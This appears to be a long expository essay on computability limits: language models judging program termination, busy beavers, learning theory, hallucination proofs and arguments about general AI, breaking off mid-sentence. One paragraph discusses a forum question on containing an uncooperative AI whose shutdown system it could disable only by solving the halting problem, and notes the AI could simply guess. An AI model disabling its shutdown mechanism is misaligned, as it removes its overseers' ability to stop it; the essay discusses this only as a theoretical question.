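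Copet and colleagues expected the task to be difficult because termination is undecidable, so the high scores surprised them. But they caution that the programs were small and self-contained, and that real software has hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for each non-terminating one. At a ratio of a thousand to one, a checker that wrongly flagged 6% of the terminating loops would raise 60 false alarms for each real fault.

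A larger test followed in January 2026. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave five language models 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), an annual contest between verification tools. About two thirds of the programs terminate on all inputs, and the rest run forever on at least one. The competition's scoring punishes errors much more than it rewards correct answers:

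- A correct "terminates" earns 2 points.
- A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if it comes with a valid witness, which is a graph of an infinite path through the program that a separate checker can confirm. Without a valid witness it earns nothing.
- "Unknown" earns nothing.
- A wrong "does not terminate" costs 16 points.
- A wrong "terminates" costs 32 points.

Under these rules, answering "terminates" is worth the risk only if the answer is more than 94% (32/34) likely to be right. To take advantage of "unknown", Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers from a model for each program and drew ten at random. If all the drawn answers other than "unknown" agreed, that was the model's answer. Otherwise the answer was "unknown". They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the scores.

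| System | Score with one answer | Score with ten votes | Valid witnesses, as a share of correct "does not terminate" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | – | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | – | – |
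| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

The maximum was 4,079 and the minimum −50,064. With ten votes, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came behind only PROTON, the tool that won the 2025 contest. The comparison is not exact because the models were not official entrants and ran on different hardware from the tools, which had 15 minutes of processor time per program. Voting helped the weaker models most, mainly by turning their wrong answers into "unknown". GPT-5's votes disagreed on only 3% of programs.

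The models were much worse at producing witnesses than verdicts. Fewer than half of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" answers came with a valid witness, and none of its failures were formatting errors. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Sultan and colleagues used a single checker, whereas the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it. They also asked for a formula that describes exactly which inputs make the program run forever. For a loop that adds 2 to x while x is even, the formula is "x is even". On 40 short programs, Claude's first attempt at a formula was right 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the graphs. The awkward graph format therefore explains some of the failures, but Claude did well with both formats on short programs, so the length of the other programs was probably a bigger obstacle.

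A "terminates" answer needs no witness under these rules, so most of the models' points came from verdicts they did not have to prove. The scores are therefore good evidence that the models can judge whether programs of this kind terminate, but weak evidence that they can prove it. The competition's programs are also public, so the models may have seen some in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the models also did well with the formula format, which was new. GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops and recursion but failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs. Every model did worse on longer code.

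### Do most programs have an easy answer?

Competition programs are a selected sample. A more general measure is the share of solvable cases among all machines of a given size. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves that a fast program can decide halting for almost all Turing machines of one common type. The share of n-state machines that the program covers approaches 100% as n grows.

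Their machines have a tape with a left end, and start on the leftmost square. If the head moves left from there, it falls off the tape and the computation ceases without officially halting. The proof has three steps:

1. Pick a machine at random. Each time it enters a state for the first time, nothing so far has determined what that state's instructions are, so it is equally likely to move left or right.
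2. If n is large, the machine will almost certainly enter a new state at each of its first k steps, for any fixed k. Its head therefore moves like a random walk.
3. A random walk that starts at the edge falls off eventually with probability 1, by a theorem of George Pólya. So for large enough k and n, nearly every machine falls off before it repeats a state.

The program only has to simulate each machine for n steps and check whether its head falls off the tape. Half of all machines fall off on their first move. A machine with a million states typically repeats a state after about a thousand steps, as in the birthday problem, and a random walk has about a 2.5% chance of staying on the tape that long. The program therefore covers roughly 97% of million-state machines, because nearly all of them fall off before doing anything interesting.

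If the tape is endless in both directions, the head cannot fall off it and the proof fails. For this model, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee a solution for only about 13.5% (1/e²) of machines, those with no instruction leading to the halt state. They call it unsatisfactory that the result depends on the type of machine. They also point out that if every text counted as a C++ program, almost all "programs" would be trivial because they contain syntax errors.

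Rybalov (2007), in *On the strongly generic undecidability of the halting problem*, proved that the share of machines that such a program leaves unanswered cannot shrink exponentially fast, whichever type of tape the machines have. If a machine M has k states, we can pad it with extra states that it never enters without changing what it does. For the machines just described, the padded copies of M make up 1/(4(n + 1))^(2k) of all n-state machines. This share shrinks as n grows, but more slowly than any exponential. If the unanswered machines became exponentially rare, they would eventually be rarer than the copies of M, and the program would have to answer for at least one copy. We could then find out whether M halts by running the program on larger and larger copies until it answered, which would solve the halting problem.

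In *On approximating real-world halting problems*, Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler (2005) studied a minimal programming language with eight commands and counted only programs with correct syntax. They proved that any algorithm for deciding whether programs in this language halt errs on at least a fixed share of the programs of size n, for infinitely many n.

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015), considered the machines that theorists use to define Kolmogorov complexity. These are called optimal, because switching to any other machine shortens programs by at most a constant number of bits. On an optimal machine U, a program C that never gives a wrong answer must leave at least a fixed share of programs unanswered. To see why, choose a number d and build another machine V, which takes inputs of n − d bits:

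1. V runs C on all programs of up to n bits until fewer than 2^(n−d) of them are still unanswered.
2. V runs every program that C has declared to halt, and collects the outputs.
3. V matches each of its 2^(n−d) possible inputs with a different string that is not among those outputs.

Because U is optimal, it has a program for each new string that is at most c bits longer than V's input, for some constant c. We can choose d to be larger than c, because writing a larger d into V adds only about log d bits to c. The new strings then all have programs of fewer than n bits. C cannot have answered for any of these programs, because they halt and their outputs would then have been in V's collection. At least 2^(n−d) programs are therefore unanswered, which contradicts step 1. So C never meets the condition in step 1, and it leaves more than one program in 2^(d+1) unanswered at every length n above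 d. A better C may have a larger d, but the share of programs it leaves unanswered still cannot shrink to zero as n grows.

These counts are weak evidence about ordinary software, because programmers don't pick instructions at random. They usually intend a loop to end and have a reason to think it will, and a ranking function is often that reason written down. This probably explains why termination provers do well on real code even though theorems about random programs give mixed results.

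### Busy beavers

Another way to find where solvable cases end is to take the smallest machines and try to settle every one. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. A machine that takes this many steps is called a "busy beaver". Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. Therefore, no program can compute S(n) for every n, but people can still work out individual values.

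The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. A mostly amateur online collaboration finished the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs et al., 2025) describes how the proof works.

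There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The proof fills in a machine's instructions only when the machine first needs them and treats machines that differ only in the names of their states as one, which leaves 181,385,789 to check. A series of programs called deciders then sorts all but 13 of these into halting and non-halting. Much like a search for a recurrent set, most of the deciders look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine can never leave. The remaining 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop. The proof assistant Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked the whole argument.

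Some six-state machines also pose problems like Collatz. One of them, called Antihydra, in effect starts with x = 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if and only if the number of odd terms so far ever exceeds twice the number of even terms. Blanchard and colleagues report that if odd and even terms appeared as randomly as heads and tails, the chance of it ever halting would be less than one in 10^224,000,000. But the sequence isn't random, and nobody has proved whether Antihydra halts. Researchers call machines like this Cryptids and have found more than a dozen with six states.

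BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided six-state machines on 30 October 2026, or 1,303 if we count equivalent machines separately. Running them for longer is unlikely to settle whether they halt. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt, found by the contributor mxdys in June 2025, takes so many steps that the number could not be written out even as a tower of powers of ten (10 to the power 10 to the power 10...). Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they know that such predictions have a poor record.

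AI systems now do part of this work. In February 2026 a participant in a Lean community (2026) forum discussion judged Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to be "just shy" of proving the four-state value. According to BusyBeaverWiki, AI has played a larger part in settling six-state machines, especially the last thousand or so, than it did in settling five-state ones. The Russian-language news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built around the model Gemini. The system discovered rules governing 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis, and proved them in Lean, another proof assistant. The rules resemble the Collatz rule and summarise many steps at once. They describe the machines' behaviour exactly, but it is still unknown whether any of the 11 halts.

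If ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent, it also cannot prove the value of S(n) for some larger n. A machine can be built that searches all possible ZF proofs and halts if it finds a contradiction. If this machine has n states and ZF could prove the value of S(n), ZF could also prove that the machine is still running after S(n) steps and so never halts. That would amount to proving ZF's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent ZF.

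According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle had 7,910 states in May 2016, 432 in August 2025 and 215 on 21 October 2026. ChatGPT helped to design some of the latest machines, and Claude helped to check them formally. ZF therefore cannot settle S(n) for any n from 215 up, but the proof for five states can be carried out in ZF. The smallest n for which ZF cannot settle S(n) is thus between 6 and 215. Aaronson had conjectured that it is at most 20. After mxdys's six-state discovery, he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should probably lower his guess, whatever it had been.

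The barrier applies to the value of S(n), which depends on the hardest n-state machines. Many individual machines with more than 215 states can still be settled. One machine with 744 states halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. In November 2026, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checkers. If the checkers are right, the 744-state machine runs forever.

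## Why no computable learner can learn every computable pattern

A termination prover starts from the text of a program, but a learner usually has only data, such as the first thousand bits that a hidden program has printed, and has to predict what comes next. The diagonal argument applies to learners too, and shows that for every computable learner, there is a computable pattern that it never learns.

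### Putnam's two demands

In 1963 Hilary Putnam turned a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to reduce learning from experience to formal rules. As Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, describes it, Putnam took Carnap's aim to be a "universal learning machine". Imagine a machine that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each bit, outputs the probability that the bit will be 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, puts Putnam's two demands roughly as follows:

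- The machine must detect every computable pattern. If some program prints the sequence, the machine's probabilities must converge on the correct bits.
- The machine must itself be computable.

No machine meets both demands. Suppose that M does:

1. Write a program that runs M on the bits printed so far and then prints whichever bit M considers less likely. If M gives both bits a probability of one half, the program prints 0.
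2. Repeat this forever. Since M is computable, the resulting sequence is a computable pattern.
3. M never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so its predictions do not converge on the correct bits. M therefore fails the first demand.

For any computable pattern, some computable learner can learn it, because a program that generates the pattern can also predict it. A single learner can learn all computable patterns if it doesn't have to be computable itself. Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, does this by combining the predictions of all programs. A second diagonal argument shows that even a semicomputable predictor can't do it. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method we can run needs restrictive assumptions, which suit some data and fail on other data.

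### A worked example

A simple predictor guesses 0 for the first bit and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. To defeat it, we always write the opposite of its prediction. It predicts 0, so we write 1. It then predicts 1, so we write 0, and so on. The result is 101010..., which is about the simplest pattern after a constant one, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong.

A slightly larger predictor learns this sequence. It has two rules, "repeat the last bit" and "flip the last bit" (which predicts 1 at the start), and uses whichever has made fewer errors so far, or "repeat" if they are level. On 101010... it makes one mistake and then uses "flip" forever. It also learns every sequence that eventually becomes constant. But the same construction defeats it:

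| Step | Errors so far (repeat, flip) | Rule in use | Prediction | Bit we write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | repeat | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | flip | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | repeat | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | flip | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | repeat | 0 | 1 |

The new sequence is 11001100.... A third rule, "flip the bit before last", would predict it, but another sequence would defeat the enlarged predictor.

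### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Since no computable predictor is universal, we might settle for one that learns every *simple* sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg worked out what this would take. His predictors are programs that take any finite string of bits, always halt, and output one bit as their prediction. A predictor learns to predict an infinite sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. Nobody has to know when that point is reached, and the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

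Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. "Always predict 0" learns a sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with zeros. To learn *every* sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n, Legg uses a predictor with one extra piece of information, the number h of programs of length up to n that print bits forever. To predict the next bit after seeing k bits, it does the following:

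1. It runs all programs of length up to n in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits.
2. It looks for a program among these whose first k bits match the data. If several match, it takes the first in a fixed order.
3. It predicts that program's next bit, or a fixed bit if no program matches.

The wait in step 1 always ends because h programs print forever. At first, the h quickest programs may include some that later stop printing, but there are only finitely many of these, so for large enough k only programs that print forever remain. Any two of the remaining programs that generate different sequences eventually print different bits, and from then on every prediction is right. Without h, the predictor could not determine whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print again, which is a form of the halting problem.

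There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of length up to n, so h takes about n + 1 bits. For n = 20, there are 2,097,151 programs and h fits in 21 bits. The whole predictor therefore has complexity n plus a term that grows like log n.

Legg then proved that a predictor cannot learn every sequence of complexity up to n if its own complexity is much lower than n. Suppose a predictor p learns all these sequences. A program that runs p and prints the opposite of each prediction generates a sequence that p always gets wrong. This program is longer than p by only a constant c. Since p does not learn the sequence, the sequence's complexity must be above n, so p's complexity must be above n − c. Letting p make random choices does not help, because the program can estimate which bit p is less likely to predict and print that one.

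There are also individual sequences that no short predictor can learn. In the worked example, neither "repeat" nor "flip" learns the sequence 11001100..., because even a predictor that follows whichever of them is doing better fails to learn it. Legg applies the same idea to all predictors shorter than n bits and obtains one computable sequence that none of them learns.

### Predictors that nobody can prove powerful

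Legg's last theorem is related to Chaitin's. If a consistent formal system can express statements of the form "predictor p learns all sequences of complexity up to n", then there is a number m such that the system proves no such statement for any n above m. If the system did prove one for a large n, a program could search through all proofs until it found one for that n, and output the predictor p named in it. Apart from a fixed part, this program needs only about log n bits to specify n, so p would have a complexity of roughly log n. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about n, which is a contradiction once n is large. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and universal machine.

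Legg says this makes such predictors impossible to find using mathematics. That is a little too strong, since he describes one for every n in his own construction, except for the value of h. We could write a version of the program for every possible h, and one would be right, but for large n we could never prove which.

### Simple algorithms that learn from data

The complexity theorem is compatible with a simple learning algorithm producing a powerful system. Legg's p is the predictor before it sees the sequence, and the data it then receives do not count towards its complexity. For example, a short program can memorise a billion-bit pattern and predict its repetitions perfectly. The extra complexity that the theorem requires is information that observing the sequence does not supply, such as which programs run forever.

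For example, the code that trains a neural network is short, but the trained network may have billions of parameters. If we treat the trained network as p, its complexity can be as high as that of the training code and training data together, so a simple training algorithm can produce a p that satisfies the theorem's lower bound. This complexity doesn't make the network a powerful predictor, since training on random noise could also make it complex.

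The sequences behind the theorem are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can print in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, it runs all programs of length up to n for 2^(n+1) steps each and follows the first one that matches the data. A short predictor would still be enough if we replaced 2^n with a much faster-growing computable limit, such as 2^(2^n). Any sequence that requires a complex predictor is therefore practically impossible to generate.

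Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, because the theories would be too complex to analyse. I think this holds only if we insist that the predictors cover uncomputable sequences.

Each of the other sequences has a short predictor whose only flaw is that it takes exponential time. Speed is the more realistic limit. Generating each bit of a sequence that defeats a predictor takes little more time than running the predictor once, so a fast predictor always fails on some sequence that is also fast to generate.

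### Gold's learning in the limit and PAC learning

Legg's definition goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning in the limit. Gold's learner receives examples one at a time and guesses a rule after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct rule, with no signal that they have settled. If a program can list all the candidate rules, and each rule always gives an answer, the learner can guess the first rule on the list that fits the data so far. Every wrong rule ahead of the right one eventually conflicts with an example. This method cannot cover all computable rules, because a diagonal argument shows that no program can list exactly those programs that always give an answer. The method would work with an uncomputable list, so the obstacle is not a shortage of data.

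Gold's learner may take arbitrarily long to settle. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, requires the learner to succeed from a finite sample of random examples labelled "yes" or "no". With high probability, it must output a rule whose error rate is within a small margin of that of the best rule in a given class. A class is PAC learnable if and only if it has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes below a, no from a upwards" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule labels a smaller number "no" and a larger one "yes".

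The standard definition allows the learner to be any mathematical function, computable or not. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues asked what changes if the learner has to be a program. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) answered one of their open questions with a class that is PAC learnable but that no program can learn, even if it may output rules from outside the class. The rules in this class classify programs. For each time limit s, the class contains the rule that answers "yes" if a program halts on its own text within s steps. Each rule is computable, and the VC dimension is 1, because raising s can only turn a "no" into a "yes". An ideal learner would choose the time limit that best fits the examples. A learning program cannot always find that limit, because a program in the examples that is still running might later halt, and a longer limit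 might then fit better.

The proof is another diagonal argument:

1. Suppose that a program learns the class. No learner can succeed on every possible labelling of a large set of inputs after seeing only half of them, so we can compute a labelling on which this one fails.
2. Since the learner succeeds on every rule in the class, no rule in the class gives this labelling.
3. Now choose the inputs to be programs that compute the labelling themselves, each of which halts on its own text exactly if its own label is "yes".
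4. Once s is large enough, the rule for s gives exactly this labelling, which contradicts step 2.

### Two kinds of undecidable learnability

Caro (2021), in *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every class whether it is learnable. Given a program M, Caro constructs a class of rules that keeps growing for as long as M runs. If M halts, the class is finite and therefore PAC learnable. If M runs forever, the class contains every rule that answers "yes" on only finitely many inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not learnable. A general test for learnability would therefore solve the halting problem. Deciding PAC learnability is even harder than the halting problem. Sterkenburg places it at level Σ₂ of the arithmetical hierarchy ("there exists ... for all"), and for some families of classes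 it is as hard as any problem at that level, so it is not even limit computable. As with Rice's theorem, this does not rule out settling the question for a particular class.

A better-known result comes from set theory instead. In 2019 Ben-David and colleagues described a learning problem whose solvability is independent of the ZFC axioms. The learner sees random numbers between 0 and 1 and must name a finite set of numbers that captures nearly as much of the probability as possible. K. P. Hart's *Machine Learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* explains that the problem is learnable exactly if, for some whole number m, there is a function that turns any m numbers into a finite list such that, among any m + 1 numbers, at least one is in the list for the other m.

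Whether such a function exists depends on how many real numbers there are. If the continuum hypothesis is true, meaning that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers, then a function with m = 2 exists. The axioms of ZFC are also compatible with there being so many real numbers that no m works. Hart points out that the proof does not use Gödel's incompleteness theorem, although Ben-David and colleagues claim that it does. Hart also showed that no such function is Borel measurable, as every computable function on the real numbers must be. So even if the continuum hypothesis is true, no program could carry out the learning by computing such a function. Ben-David and colleagues traced the problem to defining learnability by the existence of a learning function instead of a learning algorithm.

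Even when learners must be computable, whether a class is learnable can be independent of ZFC. Caro constructs a class that is learnable if and only if ZFC is consistent, so if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the class is learnable. But whether this class is learnable is a question about whole numbers and programs, and most experts on the foundations of mathematics think such questions have definite answers, whatever ZFC can prove. Whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite answer is much more controversial.

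### Must language models hallucinate?

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued that no language model can avoid this, because every language model is computable. In their formal world, a function f gives the only correct output for each input, and the model trains on examples of f. A model hallucinates there if, at every stage of its training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

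The proof resembles Legg's. It numbers the model's successive training stages and all possible questions, then defines f(i), the correct answer to question i, as some text that differs from every answer the model gives to that question at stages 0 to i. The function f is computable, yet at stage k the model is wrong about every question from k onwards. This is true at every stage, so more training cannot eliminate all the errors.

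In this construction, the truth depends on the model. If the model answers "fish" when asked what a shark is, the correct answer in the formal world may be something else. The theorem therefore shows that every model would be wrong in some possible world, but users want to know about the actual one. Xu and colleagues apply the result to the real world by saying that the formal world is part of it, but real facts do not depend on what a model answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless uses the same kind of argument to conclude that a model will always hallucinate on some queries, however large or well trained it is.

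The claim is better supported for questions that are undecidable in the actual world. A model that gave a definite answer to every halting question would be wrong infinitely often. Xu and colleagues also list computable tasks that would take existing models too long, such as writing out all 2^n strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. But an invented citation or a wrong date is an error about something a program could look up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computational abilities.

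Even if a learner gets infinitely many questions wrong, users may rarely ask them. For example, if a user asks question number i with probability 1/2^i, for i = 1, 2, 3, …, the chance of a question after number 30 is less than one in a billion. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that, for any f and any fixed distribution of questions, enough correct training data can make the probability of an error as low as we like. Their proof uses a program that memorises its training data. With enough data, it has seen nearly all the short questions, and very long ones are rare. This would be impractical in a real system, since there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space, too many to memorise. But the proof shows that the diagonal argument alone cannot explain how often models hallucinate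 in practice.

Computability theory doesn't force a model to give a wrong answer when it could decline to answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argue that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. That world is again constructed to contradict the model. In the actual world, a program is never wrong if it answers "halts" only after running the program it was asked about to its end, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task, and gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating. A model that refuses has not said anything false, though it has left the task undone.

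## Whether partial methods can add up to general capability

Termination provers and learning programs fail on infinitely many instances, yet many of them are useful over a wide range. One objection to artificial general intelligence is that usefulness of this kind could never add up to generality:

1. A generally intelligent system can solve arbitrary problems.
2. Arbitrary problems include undecidable ones, such as the halting problem.
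3. No program solves an undecidable problem.
4. Therefore no program is generally intelligent.

### "General" and "universal"

The argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. If it means "every single one", step 1 requires a *universal* solver, which is right on every instance of every problem. Nobody, including Lucas and Penrose, has shown that people meet this requirement. If "arbitrary" means "drawn from a wide range", step 1 is reasonable, but then a system only has to do well on the halting questions it is likely to encounter, which the halting theorem does not rule out.

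We can make the second sense more exact. Suppose an agent meets instance x with probability w(x), and let s(x) be 1 if it solves x and 0 if it doesn't. Its performance is the sum of w(x) × s(x) over all instances. A universal solver has s(x) = 1 for every x. A general solver has a high total when w is spread over many kinds of problem, including kinds that nobody prepared it for. It can fail on infinitely many instances and still score 99.9% if those instances have a total probability of 0.1%.

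On this definition, generality is a matter of degree and depends on w. A good chess program scores very well if w covers only chess, so anyone who claims a system is general should say which problems they mean. Computability theory can't determine which w is right.

Undecidability could matter more if an opponent chose the problems. In *Implication of Uncomputable Problems*, a question on the forum LessWrong, Nathan1123 (2025) asked whether people could contain an uncooperative AI with a shutdown system that it could disable only by solving the halting problem. But a real system would have to use a particular instance of the problem, which has only two possible answers, so the AI could guess. The designer would also need to know the right answer. A commenter replied that anyone able to build such a system could probably build one that cannot be disabled at all, and that the limits of computability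 apply to humans too.

### What a solver has to give up

No program for an undecidable yes/no question can have all three of these properties:

- *It always answers.* On every instance it accepts, it stops with a yes or a no.
- *It is always right.* It never gives a false yes or no.
- *It covers every case.* It accepts every instance of the question.

A program with all three would decide the question. A program can have any two, and the drawback depends on which one the designer gives up.

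A program can simulate any program it is given and report "halts" if the simulation stops. Its reports are always correct, but it never answers if the simulated program runs forever. A time limit would let it report "unknown" when time runs out, but the user still wouldn't know whether another hour would have been enough.

A program that simulates another program for a million steps, then guesses "runs forever" if it hasn't halted, gives an answer for every program. It is wrong about every program that halts after the millionth step, and its wrong "runs forever" answers look the same as its correct ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious an error is, and the software verification contest penalized errors heavily.

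The remaining option is to restrict the cases. In a programming language where the number of times a loop repeats must be fixed before the loop starts, all programs halt, so the answer "halts" is always right. But some computable functions have no program in such a language. For example, the language's own interpreter cannot be written in it. Otherwise, we could write a program that takes a program's text, uses the interpreter to run that program on its own text, and adds one to the result. Given its own text, this program would have to output a number one larger than its own output.

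### Running solvers side by side

Suppose we have k programs that each solve some instances of the halting problem, run forever on the rest, and never give a wrong answer. A combined program can run one step of each in rotation and stop as soon as any of them answers. It solves every instance that at least one of them solves. If the fastest program needs t steps on an instance, the combined program needs at most about k × t.

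Suppose that, of ten solvers, one needs 2,000 steps on some instance, another needs a billion, and the other eight never stop. Cycling through the solvers, one step each, gives an answer within 20,000 steps, whereas running them one after another might never get past the first.

However, the combination is itself a program, so the diagonal argument yields an instance that the combination never answers. We can add an eleventh solver for that instance, but then there is another instance that none of the eleven answers. Even an infinite collection of solvers leaves some instance unanswered if a program can list them, because one program can then run them all by starting another solver in each round. Some collections do cover every instance, such as one that contains, for each instance, a short program that prints the right answer to it and runs forever on everything else. But no program can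 list exactly the solvers in that collection.

The method also relies on the solvers never being wrong. If 20 solvers each have an independent 1% chance of answering a question wrongly, there is an 18% chance that at least one does, and the combination may stop at that answer. A combination of fallible solvers therefore needs a way to check answers.

Experiments with language models show how much coverage such combinations can gain. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems made by the research organisation Epoch AI. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. The last column of the table shows the results expected if every run had had an independent 29% chance of solving each problem.

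| Number of runs | Solved at least once | Expected if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | over 99.9% |

The runs mostly solved the same problems. Burnham also tried ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, without success. Together, all the models and runs that Epoch had collected solved 57% of the problems at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model had solved, while ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system in the collection with a web search tool.

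Later models have far surpassed these scores, but the comparison still suggests that adding a different resource helps more than making further attempts with the same one. No combined program would have scored 57%, because Epoch counted a problem as solved if any run matched the answer key, and a program without the key would have had to choose among conflicting answers.

### Breadth or a list of special cases

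Adding a method makes a system more general if the method solves instances that nobody had in mind when adding it. A table entry solves only one instance, and so does a patch for the latest diagonal program, unless the patch rests on some wider principle. A search for ranking functions works on loops that its designers never saw. The practical test is therefore to try the enlarged system on new problems.

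Methods can achieve more when one uses another's output than when they run side by side. Suppose a problem has three parts, and each of three solvers can handle a different part. None of them can solve the whole problem when they run in parallel, but they may solve it by passing partial results to one another. *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that mathematicians at Carnegie Mellon University combined SAT solvers, code written by language models, and formal proof checking in this way to solve an open problem in Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that any large enough structure must contain.

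A SAT solver takes a formula built from true/false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. People have found ways to translate problems in planning, scheduling and program verification into such formulas. Each new translation lets existing solvers work on another subject, and each improvement to the solvers then helps in all of these subjects. By contrast, adding an entry to a list of special cases doesn't improve the other entries.

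### Worst cases and typical cases

Even when every problem an agent meets is decidable, solving one may take too long. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and its own solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every instance of SAT.

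These classifications describe the worst case. A fast algorithm can solve any SAT formula whose clauses each have at most two variables, for example. Formulas with larger clauses can be very hard, but many from practical problems are manageable. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether such results limit machine intelligence, Gwern cites a planning program that solved a formula with 19.89 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into SAT. The number of ways to assign true or false to that many variables has nearly six million digits.

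The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is also NP-hard. Gwern reports that people have found exact answers for as many as 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Accepting a slightly worse answer can therefore save a great deal of computation.

Some problems are hard in typical cases too. Cryptographers try to design codes so that nearly every key is hard to find, and methods that work only on easy instances don't break such a code. But an attacker may not have to solve the hard problem. Gwern points to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which described how the US National Security Agency intercepted hardware, stole keys and exploited software faults.

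### The Ingenia theorem

Complexity theory also supplies an argument that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions and has access to data on human behaviour. Their "Ingenia theorem" concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out as follows.

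The learner receives samples from a distribution D of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is what a human did in it. It must output a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of acceptable ones in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance that a random choice from B is acceptable, and ε(n) is a small margin such as 1/n². For example, if 10 of 1,000 behaviours are acceptable and n = 100, the program has to be right 1.01% of the time, compared with 1% for random choice. The learner may fail on most attempts. This standard is very low, so a proof that nobody can meet it in reasonable time would be striking.

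The proof is a reduction from an NP-hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance:

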